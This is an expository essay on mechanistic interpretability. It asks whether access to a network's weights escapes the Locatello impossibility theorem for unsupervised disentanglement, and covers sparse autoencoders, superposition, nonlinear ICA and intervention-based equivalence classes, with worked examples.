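# Recovering a Network's Internal Variables and Recovering the Factors Behind Data: Does Access to the Weights Remove the Identifiability Problem?

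## What would it mean to recover a network's internal variables?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights so that the function does well at some task, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. The people who build a network choose the task and the training procedure, but not the intermediate steps by which the trained network gets from input to output. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out those steps. Much of the work is looking for the quantities that the numbers inside a trained network represent, usually without a list of what there is to find.

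Statisticians have long worked on a problem that looks similar. They assume that a few hidden factors produced a dataset and try to recover those factors, again without labels. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2018 that data do not determine the independent factors behind them without further assumptions. Whether this obstacle also applies to neural networks depends in part on how similar the two problems are.

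### Two recovery problems

*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) uses 100,000 artificial images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. Shape, texture and colour are data-generating factors, meaning variables in the process that produced the data. If $z$ is the list of factors and $g$ is the drawing program, then the image is $x = g(z)$. The first recovery problem is to find $z$ from a set of images without access to $g$.

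In the second problem, we are given a network already trained on the images, say to name the shape. For each image, the network computes a vector of activations at each layer. We want to recover its internal variables, which are the quantities it computes along the way that affect what its later layers do. This definition does not involve $g$ or $z$.

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, put both problems into one notation, which makes the gap between them easy to see. The network's activations are $h = f(g(z))$, where $f$ is the learned part, and the probabilities of the labels depend on the factors only through a matrix product $W^*z$. If the label is the shape, the columns of $W^*$ that belong to colour contain zeros. Zhou and Klindt prove that if the last layer has enough dimensions and training reaches the best possible loss, its activations take the form

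$$h(z) = Az + \nu(z),$$

where $Az$ is a linear mixture of whatever the label depends on and $\nu(z)$ is a remainder with no effect on the output. In the shape classifier, colour can survive only in the remainder. It is a factor of the data and, at that layer, not an internal variable.

Training gives less clean results in practice. Hermann and Lampinen trained two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to name one of the three factors, then tested how well a simple linear decoder could read each factor from the activations. Training made the target factor easier to decode than in an untrained network, unless accuracy was already at ceiling. It made the other two harder to decode, though accuracy stayed above chance. Successful decoding is weak evidence that a network uses a factor, since the decoder could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained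 AlexNet. A factor's relevance to the task is also weak evidence that the network uses it. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, the trained networks favoured colour, and shape became harder to decode in some layers of AlexNet than before training.

*An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (2024) describes networks that report the direction of a target among distracting flankers. Information irrelevant to the correct answer grew weaker in the deeper layers but did not disappear, as we would expect if it still affected the networks' behaviour. So a shape classifier may ignore colour, but we have to examine the network, not just the task description, to know whether it does.

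The mismatch also runs the other way, since a network can compute something that is no factor of its data. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite a small transformer (the architecture behind current language models) that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Each exercise has two factors, the numbers $a$ and $b$. A person would add them and subtract the modulus if the sum overshoots. The network had learned a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which treats numbers as angles on a circle and can combine them through identities such as

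$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b).$$

A product like $\cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b)$ depends on both numbers but equals neither, and nobody computed it when writing the exercises. A perfect solution to the first problem would return $a$ and $b$ but would not explain the network's method.

The two problems can coincide. Zhou and Klindt give one set of conditions under which every neuron ends up encoding exactly one factor. They assume a particular model of how the data arise, labels that depend on all the factors, exactly as many neurons as factors, activations that cannot be negative, and training that favours small activations. Outside such conditions, success at one problem is weak evidence of success at the other.

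### Features and superposition

An activation with $d$ numbers is a point in a $d$-dimensional space, with one axis per neuron. A single neuron does not always represent a single internal variable. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they now mostly study directions in the space, which need not line up with any axis. In this usage, a feature is a candidate internal variable, usually a direction together with the inputs on which it is active. It is only a candidate because a direction can track something a person recognises while later layers make no use of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires a feature to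 be causally relevant to the concept it represents.

Why should neurons be polysemantic at all? The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer with $d$ dimensions represents $m$ features with $m$ much larger than $d$. The directions then cannot all be perpendicular. Take a plane, so $d = 2$, and three directions spaced 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

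If only the second feature is active, with strength 1, a reading along $d_1$ gives $-0.5$ instead of 0. This interference is harmless if the next step discards negative readings. But it causes errors when several features are active together, so the packing is useful only if features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs.

Superposition is still a hypothesis about large models, as Barez and colleagues stress. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, as Bricken and colleagues show with a small calculation. Suppose four mutually exclusive features each predict a different next token, and the network has a single on-off neuron. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for the first two, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The loss is lower when the neuron mixes two features, so training can produce a polysemantic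 neuron without superposition.

### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few directions drawn from a long list, one can try to learn the list. The list is called a dictionary, and it is overcomplete when it has more directions than the space has dimensions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each activation as a sparse code, a set of coefficients nearly all of which are zero, and then rebuilds the activation from it. In the version of Bricken and colleagues the encoder computes

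$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big),$$

where $x$ now stands for an activation, $W_e$, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The decoder adds up directions in proportion to the code:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Each unit $i$, with its direction $d_i$ and its coefficient $f_i$, is a latent. Training adjusts everything to reduce

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

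on average over many activations. The first term punishes bad reconstruction and the second punishes large codes, with $\lambda$ setting the exchange rate. The directions have to keep length 1. Otherwise the SAE could double every direction, halve every coefficient, reproduce the same $\hat{x}$ and pay half the penalty without becoming any sparser.

Suppose the rows of $W_e$ are the three directions above, the biases are zero and $\lambda = 0.1$. The activation $x = (2,\ 0.2)$ then gives the readings $2$, $-0.83$ and $-1.17$. ReLU keeps the first and sets the other two to zero, so the two-dimensional activation has the three-dimensional code $(2, 0, 0)$. The reconstruction is $(2, 0)$. The squared error is $0.04$ and the penalty is $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$, so the loss is $0.24$.

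Bricken and colleagues applied this to a one-layer transformer, in which the layer they studied had 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and studied one run with 4,096 latents most closely. The loss contains $x$ and $\hat{x}$ but nothing about what the rest of the network does with them. They noted this and treated it as an advantage, because training never used a direction's downstream effects, so those effects could serve afterwards as a check. They also declined to say whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

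### Identifiability

In the plane, the activation $(0.5,\ 0.87)$ equals $d_1 + d_2$, so it can be read as two features active together. It is also an arrow of length 1, and a dictionary containing that arrow would express the activation with a single latent. Both readings reproduce the activation exactly. The loss is $0.2$ for the first and $0.1$ for the second, but this difference comes from a penalty the researcher chose, not from the activation, which is the same in both cases.

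Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence and assumptions determine it. Suppose two unknown numbers affect the data only through their sum, and the sum is 10. Then the sum is identifiable but the two numbers are not, because 3 and 7 predict the same data as 4 and 6. All the pairs that add up to 10 form an equivalence class, which is a set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. Some equivalence classes are harmless, such as a set of SAEs that differ only in the order or scale of their latents. But a class that contains both "two features" and "one feature" is a problem for someone who wants to know what the network computes.

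Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, separate two claims that researchers often run together. Take a method that learns a representation $f_\theta$ by minimising a loss, and a group $\mathcal{H}$ of transformations that one is willing to overlook. The representation is *statistically* identifiable if any two solutions $\theta$ and $\theta'$ that minimise the loss agree up to such a transformation:

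$$\lVert f_\theta - t \circ f_{\theta'} \rVert \le \epsilon \quad \text{for some } t \in \mathcal{H}.$$

It is *structurally* identifiable if every solution agrees, in the same sense, with the true hidden quantity $u$:

$$\lVert t \circ f_\theta - u \rVert \le \epsilon \quad \text{for some } t \in \mathcal{H}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tolerance, which is zero in the exact case. Loosely, the first property means that independent training runs reach the same answer, and the second means that this answer is correct.

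The choice of $\mathcal{H}$ matters. Nelson and colleagues restate a theorem by Roeder and colleagues about GPT-type models. Given unlimited data, perfect training and mild conditions, two such models will have the same activations just before the output, up to an unknown invertible linear transformation. Because an invertible linear transformation can map any set of axes onto any other, the theorem does not determine which individual directions are meaningful. Identifying those directions requires restricting $\mathcal{H}$ to changes of order, sign and perhaps scale.

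Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability. If $t$ maps the first solution to $u$ and $t'$ maps the second to $u$, then applying $t'$ followed by the inverse of $t$ maps the second solution to the first. If each map reaches $u$ only to within a tolerance $\delta$, the two errors add, and the transformed second solution differs from the first by at most $2C\delta$, where $C$ bounds how much the transformations in $\mathcal{H}$ can stretch distances.

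The converse fails, because runs can agree without recovering the truth. Nelson and colleagues show why with the old example of fitting a straight line to data that do not lie on one. Suppose the truth is $y = x^2$, with $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. With enough data, everyone who fits a line by least squares gets $y = x - \tfrac{1}{6}$. They have all recovered something real, the straight line nearest to the curve, but at $x = 0$ it predicts $-\tfrac{1}{6}$ where the true value is 0.

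For dictionaries, repeated training can therefore give stronger evidence against structural identifiability than for it. If SAEs trained separately on the same activations disagree by more than order and scale, that counts against structural identifiability, though both definitions concern runs that reach the minimum of the loss, and a run that stops short can differ for that reason alone. If the SAEs agree, they may all be correct, or they may share the bias of a method that looks for sparse sums of directions whether or not the network computes with them. The structural definition also assumes that a true $u$ exists. In the image example one does, because a programmer wrote the drawing program. For a trained network, Barez and colleagues add the qualification "if such features exist".

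### What the weights might add

Training an SAE on activations poses the same problem as recovering the factors behind data, because the vectors are unlabeled and the method assumes that hidden sparse causes produced them. But the researcher has much more to work with, since they can read every weight, follow a direction into the next layer, or set a coefficient to zero and see how the output changes. Someone with only a collection of photographs can't inspect $g$, the process that made them, or rerun it with one factor changed.

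Does knowing the weights make the second problem solvable when the first is not? The weights fix what the network computes on every possible input. It is not settled whether they also fix which description of that computation correctly identifies its variables, or, in Sharkey and colleagues' phrase, where to carve the network "at its joints".

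## What does the impossibility theorem for disentanglement prove?

Researchers usually call a representation disentangled when each factor behind the data has its own coordinate, so that changing one factor changes only that coordinate. The field has no agreed formal definition. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabeled data alone cannot determine such a representation.

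### Rotating two Gaussian factors

Suppose a program $g$ draws a grey square from two independent factors, its size $z_1$ and its brightness $z_2$. Each factor counts units above or below the average and follows the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\!\left(-\frac{z_1^2 + z_2^2}{2}\right).$$

Now define two new factors:

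$$\hat z_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad \hat z_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

In the plane this is a rotation by 45 degrees. It moves the point $(1, 0)$, which represents a square of average brightness and one unit larger than average, to $(0.71,\ 0.71)$. The density depends only on a point's distance from the origin, which a rotation does not change. So $\hat z_1$ and $\hat z_2$ are also independent standard Gaussians.

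A second program can take $\hat z$, rotate it back by 45 degrees and run $g$ on the result. It draws the same square from $(0.71,\ 0.71)$ that $g$ draws from $(1, 0)$. But its inputs have different effects from those of $g$. Raising $\hat z_1$ by one unit makes the square 0.71 units larger and 0.71 units dimmer, while raising $\hat z_2$ makes it larger and brighter. Both programs produce each picture equally often, so no collection of pictures, however large, is evidence for one program over the other.

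Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, trace this ambiguity to factor analysis, an old method that models data as a linear mixture of Gaussian factors. When the mixture is linear, the problem arises only with Gaussian factors. If size and brightness are instead spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$, the possible points fill a square, and a 45-degree rotation turns it into a diamond. At a corner of the diamond, one coordinate is extreme and the other has to be near zero, so the rotated factors are no longer independent. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses such differences to recover linearly mixed sources, up to order, sign and scale. It needs at most one of the sources to be Gaussian, and *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) proves identifiability under this condition for mixtures without noise.

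Theorem 1 of Locatello and colleagues shows that this way out closes when the process that makes the data may be nonlinear.

### The theorem and its proof

Take $d > 1$ factors $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ with a density of the form

$$p(z) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} p(z_i).$$

According to Theorem 1, infinitely many bijective functions $f: \mathrm{supp}(z) \to \mathrm{supp}(z)$ have both of these properties:

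$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i, j \text{ and almost every } u,$$

$$P(z \le u) = P(f(z) \le u) \quad \text{for all } u \in \mathrm{supp}(z).$$

The product form of the density means that the factors are independent. The support, $\mathrm{supp}(z)$, is the set of values that the factors can take together. A bijective function matches the points of this set one to one, so $f$ relabels the possible combinations of factors and loses none of them. (It is unrelated to the networks for which the letter stood earlier.)

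The derivative in the first property is the rate at which new factor $i$ changes when old factor $j$ changes and the other old factors stay fixed. For every pair of factors, it is non-zero everywhere except perhaps on a set of points with zero volume, which is what "almost every" means. Locatello and colleagues call $z$ and $f(z)$ completely entangled when this holds. In the second property, $P(z \le u)$ is the probability that every $z_i$ is at most $u_i$. These probabilities determine a distribution, so $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, and its coordinates are also independent.

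The proof converts arbitrary factors into Gaussian ones, rotates them, and converts them back.

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, $F_i(z_i)$, the probability that factor $i$ takes a value of at most $z_i$. Percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Apply the inverse of the Gaussian percentile function, $\Phi^{-1}$, to each of these numbers. The results are independent standard Gaussians, and so far no factor has mixed with another.
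3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix $A$ (a rotation or a reflection) that has no zero entries. The results are still independent standard Gaussians, but each now depends on all the factors.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, coordinate by coordinate, which restores the original distributions.

Suppose two factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and consider the point $(0.84,\ 0.5)$. Step 1 leaves it unchanged, and step 2 gives roughly $(1, 0)$. The 45-degree rotation gives $(0.71,\ 0.71)$, and step 4 returns $(0.76,\ 0.76)$. If the first factor drops to 0.5 while the second stays the same, the new point is $(0.5,\ 0.5)$, so changing one old factor has changed both new ones. Over many draws, the new factors are still independent and evenly spread, which would not be true if the square itself were rotated.

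To check the first property in general, write $T_i(u_i) = \Phi^{-1}(F_i(u_i))$ for steps 1 and 2 together. The construction then satisfies $T_i(f_i(u)) = \sum_j A_{ij}\, T_j(u_j)$, and differentiating both sides gives

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} = \frac{A_{ij}\; T_j'(u_j)}{T_i'(f_i(u))}.$$

The derivatives of $T$ are positive almost everywhere, so the expression is non-zero whenever $A_{ij}$ is. Locatello and colleagues obtain suitable matrices for any $d$ from the formula $A = I - 2vv^{\mathsf T}$, where $v$ is a unit vector. The entries are $1 - 2v_i^2$ on the diagonal and $-2v_iv_j$ elsewhere. For example, with $v = (0.5,\ 0.87)$, the entries are $0.5$ and $-0.5$ on the diagonal and $-0.87$ elsewhere. Infinitely many vectors work, and they give infinitely many functions $f$.

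A generator is any process that turns factors into data. Let $g$ be the real generator, and let a second generator compute $g(f^{-1}(\hat z))$. When $\hat z = f(z)$, the second generator outputs $g(z)$, so the two produce identical data. Suppose a method returns a representation that is perfectly disentangled with respect to $z$. If $\hat z$ had been the real factors, the method would have received the same data and returned the same representation, which would have been wrong because it is not disentangled with respect to $\hat z$. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) emphasise in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the result holds even with infinite data, so more data would not help.

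The data do not determine how to divide the information about the factors into separate variables, but the theorem does not imply that any of this information is missing from the data. Since $f$ is bijective, anyone who knows $\hat z$ and $f$ can compute $z$, and $z$ and $\hat z$ describe every image equally well.

### The premises

The argument depends on four premises, though the theorem itself states only the one about independent factors.

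1. The method sees samples of the data and nothing else. It has no labels, no time order, and no record of which samples belong together.
2. The factors are independent and have a density, so they vary continuously.
3. The generator can be any process at all.
4. Nobody can intervene, for instance by changing one factor and running the generator again.

The second premise is stricter than the argument needs. Shape and colour in Hermann and Lampinen's images are categories, which have no density, but a similar trick works. Number ten shapes and ten colours from 0 to 9, and suppose all hundred combinations are equally common. Replace shape $s$ and colour $c$ by the last digits of $s + c$ and $s + 2c$. Each pair of digits comes from exactly one combination, so the two digits are independent, and each depends on both shape and colour. Locatello and colleagues also expected a similar result for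 factors that are not independent, but did not prove one.

The third premise matters more, because without it we could not assume that $g(f^{-1}(\hat z))$ is a possible generator. If we knew, for example, that the real generator was linear and the factors were not Gaussian, ICA would recover the factors. The fourth premise matters for the grey square, because someone who could increase the size alone would see that "larger and dimmer" is not one of the program's controls.

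### The precursor from 1999

The impossibility was already known. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999) showed in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that nonlinear ICA always has infinitely many solutions if nothing limits the mixing function. Their construction generalises one that Darmois published in 1952.

We can see how it works with the heights $x_1$ and weights $x_2$ of a population. Define

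$$y_1 = P(X_1 \le x_1), \qquad y_2 = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1).$$

The first number, $y_1$, is a person's height percentile, and the second, $y_2$, is their weight percentile among people of the same height. Within every height group $y_2$ is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so $y_1$ and $y_2$ are independent even though height and weight are related. We could also start from weight and take height percentiles among people of equal weight, which gives a different independent pair. With more variables, each new component is a percentile among cases that agree on all the earlier variables.

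Nothing suggests that either pair contains the causes of height and weight. By the same method, any single pixel of an image could count as an independent factor, which *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) rightly treats as absurd. In the linear case, finding independent components amounts to finding the sources, but *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) uses Darmois's construction to show that this is not true in the nonlinear case.

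Hyvärinen and colleagues describe Theorem 1 as a slight variation on Darmois's result. Locatello and colleagues wrote that it might not surprise readers who knew this literature, and they claimed novelty mainly for explicitly constructing two completely entangled sets of factors. Darmois's recipe always leaves one component a function of $x_1$ alone, whereas the rotation in their construction mixes every factor into every other. In practice, both results mean that a method cannot be relied on to find the true factors just by looking for independent ones.

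### What stays possible, and what six methods achieved

Locatello and colleagues concluded that disentanglement needs inductive biases, which are preferences among solutions that fit the data equally well, not that it is hopeless in practice. A method that prefers simple programs would choose size and brightness for the grey square, because the second program needs an extra rotation. But if the pictures came from a machine with one knob for "larger and dimmer" and another for "larger and brighter", the method would still choose size and brightness, and it would be wrong. This is why Locatello and colleagues ask for biases in both the method and the data, so that the data come from a process that suits the method's preference.

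Several groups had already designed methods that they hoped would build in a useful preference. Locatello and colleagues tested six of them, all variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE encodes each image as a few noisy numbers, called a code, and rebuilds the image from them. Training penalises codes whose distribution differs from a standard Gaussian. The six variants add or change penalties to limit how much information the code can hold or to make its coordinates more independent.

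The experimenters trained more than 12,000 models, one for each combination of the six methods, six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven image datasets. All the models had the same network architecture and other training settings. Because the experimenters knew the real factors in these datasets, they could grade every model with six published measures of disentanglement.

The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the grades on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A run with a lucky seed and a poor penalty strength often beat a run with an unlucky seed and a good penalty strength.

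A user without labels would therefore need a way to recognise a good run, and Locatello and colleagues did not find one. Quantities computable without labels, such as the reconstruction error, showed no clear relation to the grades. They also reused the settings that scored best in one labelled test. On the same dataset and measure, with a new seed, these settings did at least as well as a random choice in 80.7% of trials. The figure fell to 59.3% on a randomly chosen different dataset, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the measure changed as well.

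Stronger penalties generally made the coordinates of the codes that the VAEs sampled less correlated, as the designers intended. However, most researchers use the average code for an image as its representation, and for all but one of the five methods in this comparison, stronger penalties generally made the coordinates of the average codes more correlated. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), a larger version of the study with over 14,000 models and eight datasets, reached the same conclusions about seeds and settings. It also found that the measures of disentanglement do not always agree.

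The results show that the biases of six methods from that period were not enough on small, toy-like datasets. They are also evidence against statistical identifiability, although some runs may have stopped short of the minimum. They do not test the theorem, which is true whatever the experiments show. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep learning*, find the failure unsurprising. The probability model behind a VAE has independent Gaussian factors, so it has both the rotation problem and the one Darmois found, and they see little reason to expect extra penalties to solve either.

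### Assumptions that restore identifiability

Most of the positive results since then drop one of the premises. In one approach, the observer also sees an auxiliary variable, such as the time period or country a sample comes from. The factors must be independent within each period or country, and their distributions must differ from one to another.

Suppose that the program draws grey squares on two days. On Monday both factors have variance 1, and on Tuesday the variance of size is 4. The rotated factors are independent on Monday, but on Tuesday their covariance is

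$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat z_1, \hat z_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{Var}(z_1) - \mathrm{Var}(z_2)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}(4 - 1) = 1.5.$$

An observer who knows which pictures come from which day can therefore reject the rotated factors.

Hyvärinen and Morioka turned this idea into a general proof in 2016, which Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch. In each period $\tau$, the logarithm of the data's density is a sum of one term per factor, plus a term for how the generator stretches space. The stretching term is the same in every period, so subtracting the expression for period 0 removes it. If two sets of factors, $z$ and $\hat z$, both fit the data in all periods, what remains is

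$$\sum_i a_{\tau,i}\, q_i(z_i) = \sum_i \hat a_{\tau,i}\, \hat q_i(\hat z_i) \quad \text{for every } \tau.$$

Here $q_i$ is a fixed function of factor $i$, and $a_{\tau,i}$ measures how far that factor's distribution has shifted since period 0. If there are more periods than factors and the shifts are varied enough, these equations imply that the $\hat q_i(\hat z_i)$ are a linear mixture of the $q_i(z_i)$. Ordinary ICA can undo this mixture, provided the factors are also independent over all periods together. The method recovers only a function of each factor. In the simplest models this function is the square, so the factor's sign is lost.

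Time order can also help without distinct periods. If each factor depends on its own past, one factor's current value must be independent of another's value a moment ago, which gives many more constraints than a shuffled dataset would.

Paired samples are another source of information. Take two pictures with the same size but different brightness, $z = (1, 0)$ and $z = (1, 2)$. In the rotated coordinates they are $(0.71,\ 0.71)$ and $(-0.71,\ 2.12)$, so both coordinates differ. An observer who knows that the two pictures differ in exactly one factor can rule out the rotation. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) proves identifiability results for a related setting, in which the observer has several views of the same factors through different generators.

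It is also possible to keep unlabeled, unordered samples and restrict the generator instead. One candidate is the class of conformal maps, which can bend space but preserve angles at every point. In terms of the matrix $J$ of the generator's partial derivatives, this means

$$J(z)^{\mathsf T} J(z) = c(z)\, I$$

for some function $c$ that gives the local scale. Hyvarinen and Pajunen had shown in 1999 that with two factors, a conformal generator and some further assumptions, the solution is unique up to a rotation. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* later proved identifiability for conformal maps as a class. Other restrictions limit how many observed variables each factor can influence, which is a form of sparsity. A restriction can also be too strong to be useful. If $c(z) = 1$ everywhere, then the generator must have the form $g(z) = Uz + b$ with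 $U$ orthogonal, and no nonlinear generator satisfies it.

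## Which assumptions of the theorem fail when the weights are known?

To apply the theorem to a network, let the data be the activations $h$ at one layer, let the factors be the strengths $z$ of the layer's features, and let the generator be the function $g$ that combines feature strengths into an activation, $h = g(z)$. A researcher who has the weights knows exactly how the network computes $h$ from its input, and also knows the function $D$ that computes the output from $h$, $y = D(h)$. Neither of these functions is $g$, which is part of a description of the layer and does not appear in the network's code.

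### The premises, one at a time

The theorem concerns methods that use only samples, as SAE training does. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the impossibility results directly to SAEs. In their view, training yields a sparse basis that reconstructs the activations well, but claiming that this basis is a unique set of concepts requires further evidence.

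Besides having samples, the person who trains the SAE knows which text produced each activation and can choose the texts. Such side information can restore identifiability, like the dates on the grey squares. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of samples that differ in an unknown number of concepts. Under the method's assumptions, these autoencoders recover the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. But if sentiment and topic change together in every pair, the method will not separate them. The benefit comes from the choice of texts, so someone with the paired activations but not the weights would get it too.

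The theorem also assumes independent factors with a density. Sparse features have no density, because each is exactly zero on most inputs, but the ambiguity remains. Suppose a layer has a car feature and a cat feature, each independently active on one input in ten, with a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1. When exactly one is active, let $A$ take its strength if it is a weak car (at most 0.5) or a strong cat (above 0.5). Otherwise let $B$ take it, and in either case set the other variable to 0. On all other inputs, let $A$ be the car feature and $B$ the cat feature. $A$ and $B$ are then also independent, active equally often and evenly spread, and together they determine the original two features, even though $A$ mostly tracks weak cars and strong cats.

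Real features are often not independent either. For example, cars tend to appear with roads. This makes the factors harder to identify, because the researcher can't use independence to rule out candidate sets of variables.

SAEs depart furthest from the theorem's premise that the generator can be any process. To rebuild an activation from $A$ and $B$, a decoder would have to add the car direction when $A$ alone is active at 0.4 and the cat direction when $A$ alone is active at 0.6. An SAE's decoder adds the same direction for a given variable at every strength, so it cannot use $A$ and $B$. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) shows that restricting the generator can work more generally. If the factors act on the data through sufficiently separate mechanisms, one can identify their subspaces with minimal assumptions about the factors' distribution.

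However, the linear decoder is part of the SAE and is not derived from the weights of the network under study. If a network used a different direction for strong activations than for weak ones, the SAE would still return a list of fixed directions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, write that one of the field's unstated assumptions is that an SAE finds the network's true basis and not "an arbitrary rotation" of it. They audited ten interpretability papers and found no section devoted to such assumptions, although six papers discussed some of them. The audit had a single coder and a hand-picked sample, so it does not estimate how common the omission is. They also report finding no such section in a set of 30 papers, but those coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which were unlikely to reveal a section in the main text.

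The remaining assumption, that nobody can intervene, is false for a network. A researcher can set one coordinate of an activation to zero, hold the others fixed, and rerun the later layers on the same prompt as often as they like. Experiments on a patient or an economy allow far less control and repetition.

But interventions resolved the grey square example partly because the drawing program had only two controls, size and brightness. A layer has no such short list of controls, so a researcher can push the activation along any direction, and the later layers will process the result. The experiment shows what a push in that direction does, but not whether the direction is one of the network's own variables.

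### Reading the program instead of guessing it

A defender of interpretability can still make a strong case that the theorem is irrelevant. The two programs that drew identical grey squares contained different code, so an observer who could read the code would know which program had run. An interpretability researcher is in a similar position, with access to the network's weights as well as its outputs.

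Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to its memory. People who reverse engineer software get no variable names and even have to work out how the memory divides into variables, yet they often succeed. They read the code, which is a finite description of what happens on every input, rather than inferring the program from a sample of its outputs, which would be hopeless with so many possible inputs. Anyone who thinks the theorem blocks interpretability should explain why it does not also block reverse engineering software.

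I think the defender is right that Theorem 1, as stated, does not apply to someone who has the weights. The theorem shows that an observer cannot tell which of two mechanisms ran, but here we know which one did. We still need to find out whether one known mechanism can have two equally accurate descriptions that use different variables.

### The same ambiguity inside a network

Take a layer with two activations, whose sum is the output:

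$$h = (3,\ 1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2 = 4.$$

We can describe the same layer with two other variables:

$$u_1 = h_1 + h_2, \qquad u_2 = h_1 - h_2.$$

Now $u = (4,\ 2)$ and $y = u_1$. The network adds two quantities in the first description, but in the second it passes one quantity on and ignores the other.

We can test them by setting each variable to zero in turn while holding its partner fixed. The values of $u$ give $h$ as $h_1 = (u_1 + u_2)/2$ and $h_2 = (u_1 - u_2)/2$.

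| Intervention | Resulting $h$ | Resulting $u$ | Output $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set $h_1$ to zero | $(0,\ 1)$ | $(1,\ -1)$ | 1 |
| Set $h_2$ to zero | $(3,\ 0)$ | $(3,\ 3)$ | 3 |
| Set $u_1$ to zero | $(1,\ -1)$ | $(0,\ 2)$ | 0 |
| Set $u_2$ to zero | $(2,\ 2)$ | $(4,\ 0)$ | 4 |

Setting $h_1$ to zero gives 1 and setting $u_1$ to zero gives 0, but these results do not conflict, because they come from different experiments. Each description predicts all four outputs correctly, because in every row the two entries of $h$ add up to $y$, and $u_1$ equals $y$.

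Nothing here depends on the layer being so small. Let $m$ be any invertible function, linear or not, and define $u = m(h)$. The rest of the network computes

$$y = D(h) = D\big(m^{-1}(u)\big).$$

If a researcher replaces $h$ with another vector $\tilde h$, the first description predicts $D(\tilde h)$ and the second predicts $D(m^{-1}(m(\tilde h)))$, which is the same number. The central move in the theorem's proof is likewise to relabel the variables and then undo the relabelling before the next step. This works just as well when $D$ is known. If the coordinates of $h$ are independent and have a density, $m$ can even be one of the theorem's own entangling functions, in which case $u$ also has the same distribution as $h$.

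Interventions still rule out many descriptions. If the output depended on $h_1$ alone, it would be 0 in the first row of the table, which it is not. The claim that the network uses $u_2$ is also wrong, because setting $u_2$ to zero leaves the output at 4. But we cannot use interventions to tell apart descriptions that both state the effects correctly.

Joshi and colleagues group explanations into equivalence classes, each containing the explanations that an investigator cannot tell apart with the methods available. With access to the weights and the ability to intervene, an investigator can distinguish explanations that samples alone cannot, but the remaining class may still contain more than one. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If editing an activation makes refusals more frequent, the researcher may conclude that the edit has this effect under the conditions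 tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) defines an explanation as identifiable when exactly one algorithm meets the agreed criteria for a valid explanation. If the only criterion is that it predict the effects of interventions, the explanation of our toy layer is not identifiable. Adding a preference for simplicity would select $u$, because one variable is enough to give the output.

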